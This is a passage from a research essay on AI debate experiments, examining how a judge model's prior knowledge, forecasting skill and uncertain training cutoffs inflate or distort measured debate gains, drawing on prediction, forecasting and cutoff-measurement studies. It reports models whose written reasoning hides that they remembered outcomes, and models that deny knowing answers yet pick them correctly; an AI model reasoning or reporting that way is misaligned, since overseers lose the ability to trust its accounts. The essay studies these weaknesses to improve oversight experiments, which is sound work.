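where both probabilities refer to published hypotheses. In its illustration, the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful but only 36% hold up, a gap of 56 percentage points. A model trained on that literature would expect effects far too often.

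A model that expects most studies to find an effect would overestimate how often effects exist, but it would be right about most new papers, because they come out of the same biased process as earlier ones. Of the 1,774 findings for which Li and colleagues scored direction and significance, 94% were effects. The prompt also told GPT-6 Sol not to answer "null" merely because it was unsure, so a model that gave a null result a 30% chance should still predict an effect. The 16% therefore shows that the model rarely predicts a null result, but not that it is certain an effect exists.

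The scoring may also explain part of the failure. GPT-6 Sol did not predict a significant effect for 39% of the null papers, but it matched only 16%. It probably called many of the others non-significant but still named a direction, which counts as a miss. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, did this in a later test, where it had the data. It calculated almost the same figures as a paper on magnesium and depression and wrote that there was no significant association, but it entered the direction as "negative" and failed.

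### What happens when only the wrong guesses are kept

An experimenter can remove guessable findings by asking the judge every question in advance and discarding the ones it gets right, but this changes the mix of findings. Suppose the experimenter draws 100 questions in the proportions that Li and colleagues scored, so that 94 concern effects and 6 concern null results. At the reported rates, the judge correctly guesses 78 of the effects and 1 of the nulls, for a blind accuracy of 79%. Discarding those 79 questions leaves 16 effects and 5 nulls. Null results rise from 6% of the set to 24%, and the remaining effects are ones the judge expected to be absent or to point the other way.

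The judge holds a sensible but wrong belief about each of these 21 questions, so if it repeats its guesses, its blind accuracy will be 0%. Suppose each debate offers two answers, the true finding and the judge's guess. A debate so confusing that the judge chooses at random would raise its accuracy to 50%, which looks like a great success. A judge that always picked the answer that seemed less likely would get all 21 right without reading the arguments, but it would get the other 79 of the original 100 questions wrong.

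With the unfiltered set, even a perfect debate can raise the judge's accuracy by only 21 points. The experimenter could put back 21 of the correctly guessed questions, which would bring blind accuracy to 50% and make the contrarian rule useless, but the judge would still begin each debate leaning towards one answer. The experimenter cannot tell from a single guess per question which questions leave the judge favouring neither answer.

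Li and colleagues deliberately built this tilt into BioStudyBench. They told the final classifier that null results, findings that contradict expectations and odd pairings of variables are the hardest to recall, and asked it for variety that included nulls. This makes sense when an agent can analyse the data, because it can then correct a wrong expectation. With access to the data, each of the eight models they tested corrected between 69% and 84% of the claims it had got wrong without it. A debate judge can use only the arguments to correct a wrong expectation.

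Even after this screening, models could still guess some of the findings. Li and colleagues ran each model three times on the 25 tasks without data or tools. A model passed a task if its estimate fell inside the paper's confidence interval or, for an association, if it matched the direction and significance. On average, GPT-6 Astra passed 50.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 40.0%. The other five models passed between 24% and 27%. With data and with search tools that returned only older records, the eight models passed between 56% and 94.7%, an average gain of 47 points.

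Several things could explain why so many guesses still succeeded. GPT-6 Sol screened the tasks but was not one of the eight models tested, and other models may guess correctly where it failed. Some of its misses may have been bad luck. More than half the tasks also require a number, and a rough guess can fall within a wide confidence interval. Each of the 25 tasks counts for four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

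GPT-6 Luna, however, passed only 24.0% without data, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's rate, even though Luna's stated cutoff is slightly later. An experimenter who chooses a more capable judge because it can follow the arguments better may also get one that guesses more of the answers.

### Predicting results in other fields

Earlier models could already guess findings they had not read. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Each of its 200 expert-written items pairs a real abstract with a version with altered results. The models scored 81.4% on average, and 171 human experts scored 63.4%. Models with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, did about as well as larger ones.

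Luo and colleagues measured which version of the abstract each model assigned a higher probability, rather than asking it for an answer, so an awkward edit could have revealed which abstract was altered in some items. But the models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, which suggests that they were using the background and methods to work out the result. A debate judge will usually learn a study's methods from the debaters, and this alone may help it guess the result.

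Evidence on whether such predictions depend on memory is mixed. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) had models rank possible drug targets for a disease and compared the rankings with the targets researchers took into clinical trials. Llama 3.1-70B had an AUROC of 0.752 on trials from before its cutoff and 0.741 on later ones. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average change across all the models was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no sign that they relied on remembering the trials.

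*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) found the opposite when models predicted whether late-stage cancer trials would finish or stop early. GPT-5.5's score on the same kind of measure fell by 0.197, to 0.647, on trials resolved after its cutoff. Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.590 and 0.574, no longer clearly better than guessing. For only one of the nine trials that stopped from July 2026 onwards was the stated reason an interim analysis of its results. The reasons given for the others were sponsors' decisions, funding, recruitment or drug supply, which a model can hardly infer from the science.

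In economics, models can guess both the direction and the size of an effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies and compared the forecasts with results released after the models' cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The errors were small partly because many of the effects were small, but GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was still about half that of always predicting zero (0.021 compared with 0.040). The sample also favours well-documented studies, which Vivalt notes may be the easiest to forecast.

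### Experiments in AI research

AI research is a convenient source of new findings for a debate experiment because the researchers running the experiment can check the answers themselves. In 2025, models without special training seemed poor at predicting which ideas would work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They used 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training cutoff. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% without special training and 77% after fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 earlier pairs. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the fine-tuned system got 29 right and the majority vote of five experts got 22.

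The 51.9% may reflect some ability, although it looks like chance. Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. Fine-tuning also works on much smaller models. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), fine-tuned small models matched or beat GPT-5 on comparisons from 2024 onwards, even though GPT-5 had a later cutoff than the one small model whose cutoff is known. A judge with extra training on a field's older papers may therefore be a poor choice for questions about its new ones, because it may guess the findings.

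Newer models do well without fine-tuning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to machine-learning programs, ran the experiments and asked five models to predict the new scores. Because the experiments were new, the models had no published results to remember. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of 269 changes, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so for 69%. The size of a change was harder to predict. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half the variation in outcomes, and every model underestimated large changes. When the score moved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a move of about 1.2.

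Older results from the same line of work can make these guesses much more accurate. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 ranked proposed experiments by how much each would improve a system. Its ranking had an average correlation with the real one of 0.51 when it saw only the description, and 0.77 when it also saw records of earlier experiments on the same system. On one system, adding the records helped far more than letting the model reason for longer.

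Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw an even larger jump in *Proof of Time*, where they asked models to predict the later work of particular professors. Average accuracy rose from near zero to about two-thirds once the models could search files that included the professors' earlier publications. A debater who quotes related older studies may therefore help the judge guess the new result without presenting any evidence from the new paper. To separate this effect from that of the new paper's evidence, an experimenter could also measure the judge's accuracy with the older studies alone.

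### Findings that resist guessing

Accuracy depends heavily on the form of the question. Even without tools, the models Ye and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum when placing a model's benchmark score in one of five 20-point bands. Predicting which of four award levels a conference paper would reach was much harder. Even with tools, the eleven models scored between 0% and 34% on 122 papers from 2025. Awards depend on the committee's taste and on the competing papers, and the abstract contains little information about either.

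The specific outcomes of laboratory experiments are also difficult to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Multiple-choice questions were the easiest and numerical ones the hardest. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and asked for a written answer. Chemistry was the hardest field on average, and experts got 9% of its questions right. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

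These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-6 Sol's 83%, because naming the direction of an association is much easier than predicting a measurement. A debate usually gives the judge two answers to choose from, which makes guessing easier than on an open question, so the experimenter should measure blind accuracy with the same two options.

It would help if a judge could tell which findings it can guess, but whether it can depends on how the experimenter asks. Sehwag and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and rate how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. Neither rating tracked the models' accuracy. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to predict to about 80% on those they considered very predictable, and the models also did better on questions that experts rated as predictable. Vivalt instead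 asked for a range of likely values, and wider ranges tended to come with larger errors.

People's mistakes are a poorer guide to what models find hard than their ratings are. On BrainBench, the correlation between which items experts got wrong and which ones models found hard averaged only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. An experimenter who screens questions on one model may therefore learn something about how another will do, but questions that stump people may be easy for a model judge.

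The size of an effect is usually harder to guess than its direction, so the experimenter could instead ask the judge for its best estimate and have the debaters argue over whether the true figure is higher or lower. If the judge's estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, it has no reason to prefer either answer. But in Bansal and colleagues' results, the models' predictions were too close to zero for large changes. A judge with the same bias could beat chance on those questions without the debate by always choosing the answer further from zero.

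## Elections and resolved forecasts: outcomes that earlier trends give away

Building BioStudyBench required finding out when each biomedical result first became public. Forecasting platforms save researchers most of that work. On Metaculus, people give probabilities for future events, and on prediction markets such as Manifold and Polymarket, they bet on such events with play or real money. Each question has an opening date, a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Once the outcome is clear, the platform "resolves" the question by announcing the answer. Researchers can then select the questions that resolved after the judge's training cutoff.

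Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found thousands of Manifold questions from the second half of 2024, but some were personal, such as whether the question's writer would lift weights that day. Some recorded answers are also wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite disputed rulings on Polymarket, and an error rate of 1–5% when a search-based AI system resolved questions that a model had written. When the recorded answer is wrong, the experimenter will mark the judge down for believing the honest debater.

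### What a judge can work out in advance

Often the best guess is that nothing will change. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares forecasts by people and AI systems, uses templates to generate many of its questions, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a given date or whether a vaccine for a given disease will exist by then. A judge that assumes no change will usually be right about both. In elections, officeholders often win another term, and the first polls may predate the cutoff. Summits and championships mostly take place on the announced dates.

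The training data may also contain other people's forecasts. In May 2023, Manifold users began betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model trained on the site's pages could copy their odds.

Suppose a judge's training data ends in June and the question is whether a state governor will win re-election in November. If governors in comparable races have won four times out of five, the odds of a win are 4 to 1. If the governor also leads the June polls by a margin that past winners had twice as often as past losers, the odds double to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

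The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With p = 8/9, the judge scores (8/9 − 1)² ≈ 0.012 if the governor wins and (8/9 − 0)² ≈ 0.790 if the governor loses. Over nine such elections, with eight wins and one loss, the average is about 0.10, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The judge's blind accuracy is 89% without having read anything about the results, so even a perfect debate could correct only one answer in nine.

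Brier scores also depend on how predictable the events are. Paleka and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who always answers 5% averages 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance of happening. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a judge has learned the outcomes. The experimenter should compare it with the score of a simple rule, such as "no change", on the same questions.

Elections cause a further problem because many other outcomes depend on them. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. If it assumes that one candidate will win and is right, it will do well on a large share of the questions. Fifty questions about a new government's policies may therefore be closer to one independent question than to fifty, so using questions about many unrelated events is safer.

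### Real and prompted ignorance

Forecasting researchers also want models that don't know how events turned out. Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often backtest, which means testing models on events that are already over. A model with a recent cutoff may remember most of those events. If a prompt could make the model disregard them, researchers could use every resolved question in the archives to test forecasters and run debate experiments.

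Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments and nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' stated cutoffs ran from April 2024 to January 2025. Of the questions, 201 resolved before the earliest cutoff, so any of the models could have learned the answers in training. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model should have. Each model gave probabilities with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers ran every question three times and averaged the answers.

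On the later questions, where the ignorance was real, the models' average Brier score was 0.24, close to the 0.25 of a constant 50% answer. On the earlier ones it was 0.11. (The study's table describes 0.11 as a score under the instruction, but its other figures fit better if it is the score without one.)

If the instruction to forget the events worked, the two groups would score about the same. It closed 48% of the original gap, leaving 52%. The remaining gap was 0.086 Brier points for the three models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the other six.

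The Brier score of 0.24 is encouraging for an experimenter who wants an ignorant judge, but it does not show that blind accuracy was near 50%. A judge that is 90% sure of every answer and right 71% of the time also scores about 0.24, because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The experimenter therefore also needs to look at the judge's accuracy and individual probabilities.

### Whether the later questions were harder

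Li, Wang and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder to forecast, using the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The earlier and later questions were about equally difficult, at least for people. The users scored 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011, while the models did worse on the later group by 0.13.

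The researchers also found a natural experiment in the models' different cutoffs. Questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff of September 2024 but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's, which was around the end of the year. Given the same questions and instruction, GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek scored 0.136 (lower is better). On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek scored 0.23, so DeepSeek did better only where its training data could have included the answers.

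Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, rising by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and by about 0.17 for DeepSeek in January 2025. If harder questions had caused this, both models' scores would have worsened at the same time.

The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek is good evidence but an imperfect experiment. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage by comparing a model with an otherwise identical one that never saw the later data, but these two models differ in much more than their cutoffs. Their comparison is also reported without a sample size or margin of error.

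The main comparison has another weakness. A model that obeyed the instruction would be forecasting from the start of 2023, about a year before the last of the earlier questions resolved but more than two years before the later ones did. Forecasts generally get less accurate further ahead, so some of the gap that remained under the instruction may come from the longer forecasting distance rather than from memory. The human scores can't show whether it does, because nobody asked the Metaculus users to ignore later information. The natural experiment avoids this problem because both models got the same questions and the same imposed date.

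### Why clean reasoning does not show ignorance

Telling a model to ignore what it knows can change which facts it mentions, but the same weights still produce the probability. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events such as elections leave a deeper trace in the model. If so, the instruction is least reliable for some of the questions that are easiest to find.

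The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the leak. The researchers had GPT-4o check the reasoning for internal contradictions and for references to anything after the imposed date, and human annotators agreed with its verdicts on 94% of a sample of 36. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning from the three reasoning models and 98.2% from the others contained no such reference. The gaps remained, and they were slightly larger with step-by-step reasoning (0.097) than with direct answers (0.067).

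One forecasting question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare within a year, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and answered 4%. Its answer may be so far below the starting point because it recalled that the war continued, or because it was reasonably pessimistic. Its written reasoning fits both explanations, and only comparing scores over many questions can separate them.

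Some leaks are obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% when asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, and it referred to ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it should not have known about. An audit can remove answers like this, but the answers that pass may still depend on memory. Similarly, a debate judge might carefully explain why the honest debater's evidence persuaded it when it had remembered the outcome from the start.

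### Attempts to make models forget more reliably

Prompting a model to ignore facts from after a given date works much better when the question asks about those facts directly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B to answer as if they had an earlier cutoff, and counted a success when the answer changed accordingly. The models succeeded on about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was president on a given date, but on only 19.2% of questions where a later event had affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after that cutoff.

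Reasoning models did far better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%. This is compatible with *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, where reasoning models had the larger gaps, because the two studies measure different things. A model that reasons about the Olympics can notice that 2021 depends on the pandemic and answer 2020 instead. No comparable check exists for a probability, because a forecaster who didn't know the outcome could reasonably say either 4% or 15%.

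In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the prompt by having the model state its imposed cutoff in a short sentence and then recall one relevant fact, with its year, from before that date. The table shows the percentage of indirect questions for which each of three models chose the correct answer. The researchers kept only questions that all three models could answer without a cutoff, so the figures are not comparable with those from the earlier study.

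| Model | Basic instruction | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

The recall steps helped, but the models still failed on 30–41% of the questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate, perhaps because the reasoning brought later facts into the text before the model answered.

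Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The recall steps raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a prompt that only made the model answer "no" more often would also have raised the score.

Low leakage can also come from poor answers. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict a company's share price a year after an imposed date. It counted an answer as leaked if the model knew the true price when asked directly and its prediction was very close to that price. An explicit instruction not to use later information cut GPT-4o's leakage rate from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts grew from $72 to $491. GPT-4o mostly stopped giving the price it remembered, but it didn't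 forecast like someone at the earlier date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed fairly close to the analysts, with an average gap of $84, but still leaked 44% of the time.

Asking the model to play an ignorant person has similar limits. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of real items and invented ones with the same surface form. Models playing people who knew nothing about either still rated well-regarded real items differently from their invented counterparts. Experimenters could use such pairs to test a judge even on questions with no correct answer.

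More recent methods go beyond prompting. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks the date of each claim and forecasts only from claims it has verified as early enough. This reduces leakage but also lowers accuracy, especially on tasks where the model had relied more on later information. *TEMPO* (2026) instead trains the model to choose its evidence by date, on the view that it needs to stop using later facts, not forget them.

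Both methods suit forecasting better than debate. A forecaster should use no information from after the imposed date, but a debate judge has to consider the new evidence that the debaters present while ignoring the same facts in its own memory. A filter that blocked every claim about later events would also block that evidence.

### Questions that reveal their own answers

A judge with no memory of an outcome may still infer it from the fact that the question is being asked. Suppose that in 2021 a platform asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a researcher in 2025 treated that question as having a known answer, the answer had to be "no", because a "yes" was not yet possible. Paleka and colleagues give this example and call the problem logical leakage.

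When a question has a distant deadline, the fact that it has already resolved often gives away the answer. One dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial to forecast for the same reason. A judge can make this inference if it knows, or only suspects, that the experimenter already has the answer.

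The remedy is to keep a question only if researchers could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time of the experiment. This removes many questions with long deadlines, including some that did not resolve early, because the rule must apply whatever the outcome was.

Questions written afterwards from news reports also reveal their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. A forecaster at the time would have said "almost certainly not", but nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened. A judge that recognises this kind of question can answer "yes" without knowing about the event.

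Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any articles. On Daily Oracle, a dataset of questions that a model wrote from news reports, DeBERTa was right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, according to the paper's main text, and up to 80% of the time on questions with four options, according to an appendix. Random guessing would score 25% on the four-option questions. On human-written questions, DeBERTa scored only 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold. A model this old and weak could hardly have forecast the events, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

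Some researchers add altered versions of such questions with the opposite answer. This helps, but many of the questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. In a debate, matching the wording of the two answers, as with the news claims, would remove much of this clue. Training a small classifier on the finished set is an easy way to check for clues that remain. If the classifier can pick the right answers, a more capable judge probably can too.

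### Forecasting skill as a limit on the gap

AI forecasters have improved greatly since most of these studies. In Metaculus's FutureEval contest, the ten best bots compete as a team against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer lead could easily be due to chance, but that does not prove the teams were equal. Four of the professionals individually outscored every bot.

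The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. On 20 August 2026, with the summer round still under way, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that enters such contests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving.

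None of these results measures blind accuracy, because the systems can usually look things up, which a debate judge should not be able to do. Metaculus generally gives its own bots a news search service. De Neufville describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tested six models on resolved questions from news reports and Polymarket, counting only questions that opened after each model's stated cutoff. The models averaged 58.7% accuracy without search and 68.8% when they could search articles from before a simulated forecast date. About three in ten questions in the full collection were not yes-or-no, so random guessing would probably score somewhat below 50%.

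The same experiment shows that older questions can exaggerate a model's skill. Without search, GPT-5.4 was right on 69.2% of all 120 questions but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its cutoff, which implies about 83% on the other 65. Remembered outcomes may not explain the whole difference, because some of those 65 questions could have resolved after the cutoff, and the model's background knowledge would have been more up to date for them.

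Blind accuracy will probably rise as general-purpose models become better forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts them only about six months behind the specialised systems. If a judge's blind accuracy rises from 59% to 75% while its informed accuracy stays at 95%, the knowledge gap shrinks from 36 points to 20, even though the judge has read nothing new about the events. A later cutoff would shrink the gap further. An experimenter can avoid that by choosing newer questions, but this does not remove the judge's skill at guessing.

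Better forecasting can help the experimenter choose questions if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Its 50% answers then identify questions on which it has no useful lean. The experimenter can keep only those questions without looking at the outcomes, which avoids the tilt towards surprising results that comes from discarding the judge's correct guesses. A stronger forecaster will give fewer 50% answers, so the experimenter has to start with more questions. The experimenter also has to test the judge's calibration. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident, and Chi and colleagues found that models could retrieve relevant evidence and still give poor probabilities.

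## Finding the date at which a judge's knowledge ends

Chi and colleagues counted only questions that opened after each model's stated cutoff, and most of the experiments described so far chose their material in a similar way. Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on that date. Developers publish it to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. They don't guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events, and a debate experiment needs that guarantee.

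### Locating the drop in news knowledge

The most direct test is to ask a model about dated events and find the date after which it stops answering correctly. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik and colleagues gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had DeepSeek-V3 write about 8,400 candidate questions from them. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven a week, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions like the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because it is 5 May every year.

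Each model had to answer briefly, without speculating, and write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer against a reference answer, giving 2 points for a full match, 1 for a partial match and 0 for none. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those given by two people.

The researchers put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm called PELT to find where the average changes. PELT cuts the sequence into stretches and represents each stretch by its average. Extra cuts always fit the scores better, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each one and looks for the cuts that minimise

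misfit + penalty × number of cuts.

The misfit is typically the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of its stretch. Suppose a model averages 1.6 on 100 questions and 0.2 on the next 100. A cut between the two groups lowers the misfit by 98. If the second average were 1.5, the cut would lower it by only 0.5. With a penalty of 10, PELT would make the cut in the first case but not in the second. The researchers don't have to decide in advance how many cuts to make.

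xAI's Grok-4 had the cleanest boundary of the three models compared here. It averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, and PELT placed its cuts on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025. The stated cutoff is November 2024.

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop is close to the stated cutoff of January 2025. An experimenter who took the first drop as the cutoff would have assumed that the judge knew nothing about nearly two years of events, many of which it did know about.

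Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's initial training data may have ended in early 2023, with selective updates later. Their other results make this explanation doubtful. Eleven of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a boundary between 19 and 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine stopped collecting data at the same time. A shared cause seems more likely, such as harder questions after that date or thinner coverage in web data they all used.

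GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, had a single drop, from 0.72 to 0.19, in September 2023. Pęzik and colleagues give its stated cutoff as July 2024, while *MADE* (2026), a benchmark built from medical device reports, gives June 2024. The model's own answer, when asked, was September 2021. Its scores were low even before the drop, so it could have some knowledge of events from early 2024 that doesn't show in the average.

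### What a refusal can hide

A score of 0 can mean that the model didn't know the answer or that it declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its last boundary, Grok-4 77% and GPT-OSS-120B 32%. Developers may train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, and it may then decline even when its training data covered the event. Pęzik and colleagues therefore track refusals separately, but readers cannot tell from a refusal rate what the model would have answered if pressed.

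The August 2024 version of GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the questions it was asked about events after late October 2023, which matches its stated cutoff of that month. Paleka and colleagues asked the same version when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, telling it that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023. With this prompt, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco. The plan for the meeting became public only on 8 November, after the model's stated cutoff.

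Paleka and colleagues caution that they cannot confirm this as leakage, since the press had already discussed a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the most likely date. For a debate experiment, whether the model remembered or guessed matters less than the fact that one sentence in the prompt turned a refusal into a correct answer, because a judge can use a good guess as easily as a memory.

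*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of the effect of allowing refusals. It has 9,000 four-option questions about the Chinese and American economies and markets, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. On the questions from 2026, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 53.8% of the time when it had to pick an option. When it could also answer "IDK", it did so 96.4% of the time and answered only 3.5% of the questions correctly. An experimenter who allowed "IDK" would conclude that GPT-6 Astra knew almost nothing about 2026. The forced-choice format is the relevant one for a debate judge, which has to pick a side.

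A model can also say it doesn't know an answer and still choose correctly. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 American financial facts, each tied to a date. GPT-5 picked the right value for 61% of the facts it said it did not know, when guessing would have scored about 27%. For example, it chose Intel's exact closing price for January 2021 and labelled it a guess. It was right on 95% of the facts it said it knew, so its denials still carried some information. But selecting questions by the judge's own report, as Guo and colleagues did with news claims, does not reliably exclude facts the judge knows.

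### Different dates for different subjects

The table compares stated and measured cutoffs. The news results come from *LLMLagBench*, those on US financial facts from Qian and colleagues, and those on Chinese and US markets from *FinCutBench*.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | News |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024, after a partial drop in February 2023 | News |
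| GPT-OSS-120B | June or July 2024 | September 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023, after a partial drop in February 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | US financial facts |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | US financial facts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Chinese and US markets |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Chinese and US markets |
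| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Chinese and US markets |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Chinese and US markets |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Chinese and US markets |

Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of financial facts ended more than two years before its knowledge of news. The method may explain part of this gap, since the model got only 43% of the financial facts right overall and a small drop in accuracy is hard to date. But *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) also found that the cutoff depends on the task. Across 15 models asked about monthly economic conditions, the measured cutoffs spanned 22 months and were up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the cutoff with the same kind of question that the debates will use.

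A measured cutoff later than the stated one can invalidate a debate experiment, while an earlier one does little harm. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured cutoff was four months later than its stated one. When Li, Wan and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of the questions, they mostly got dates between March and June 2026, so the exact month is uncertain, but even March is later than the stated cutoff.

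For some models, researchers disagree about whether a stated cutoff exists. In their table for BioStudyBench, Li and colleagues list cutoffs of December 2025 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B. Li, Wan and colleagues found no applicable stated cutoff for either model, and measured cutoffs of June 2026 for DeepSeek and March 2026 for Qwen. They tested DeepSeek's 17 October update, which may differ from the version in BioStudyBench.

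A judge may also have some knowledge of events after its measured cutoff. *FinCutBench* places the cutoff at the first month in which accuracy has settled at a lower level, which can still be above chance. Claude Haiku 4.5's measured cutoff matches the date through which Anthropic calls its knowledge reliable, but its training data continue until July 2025. The model may have learned about individual events from those five months, but too few to raise its average accuracy.

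### How later facts reach a model

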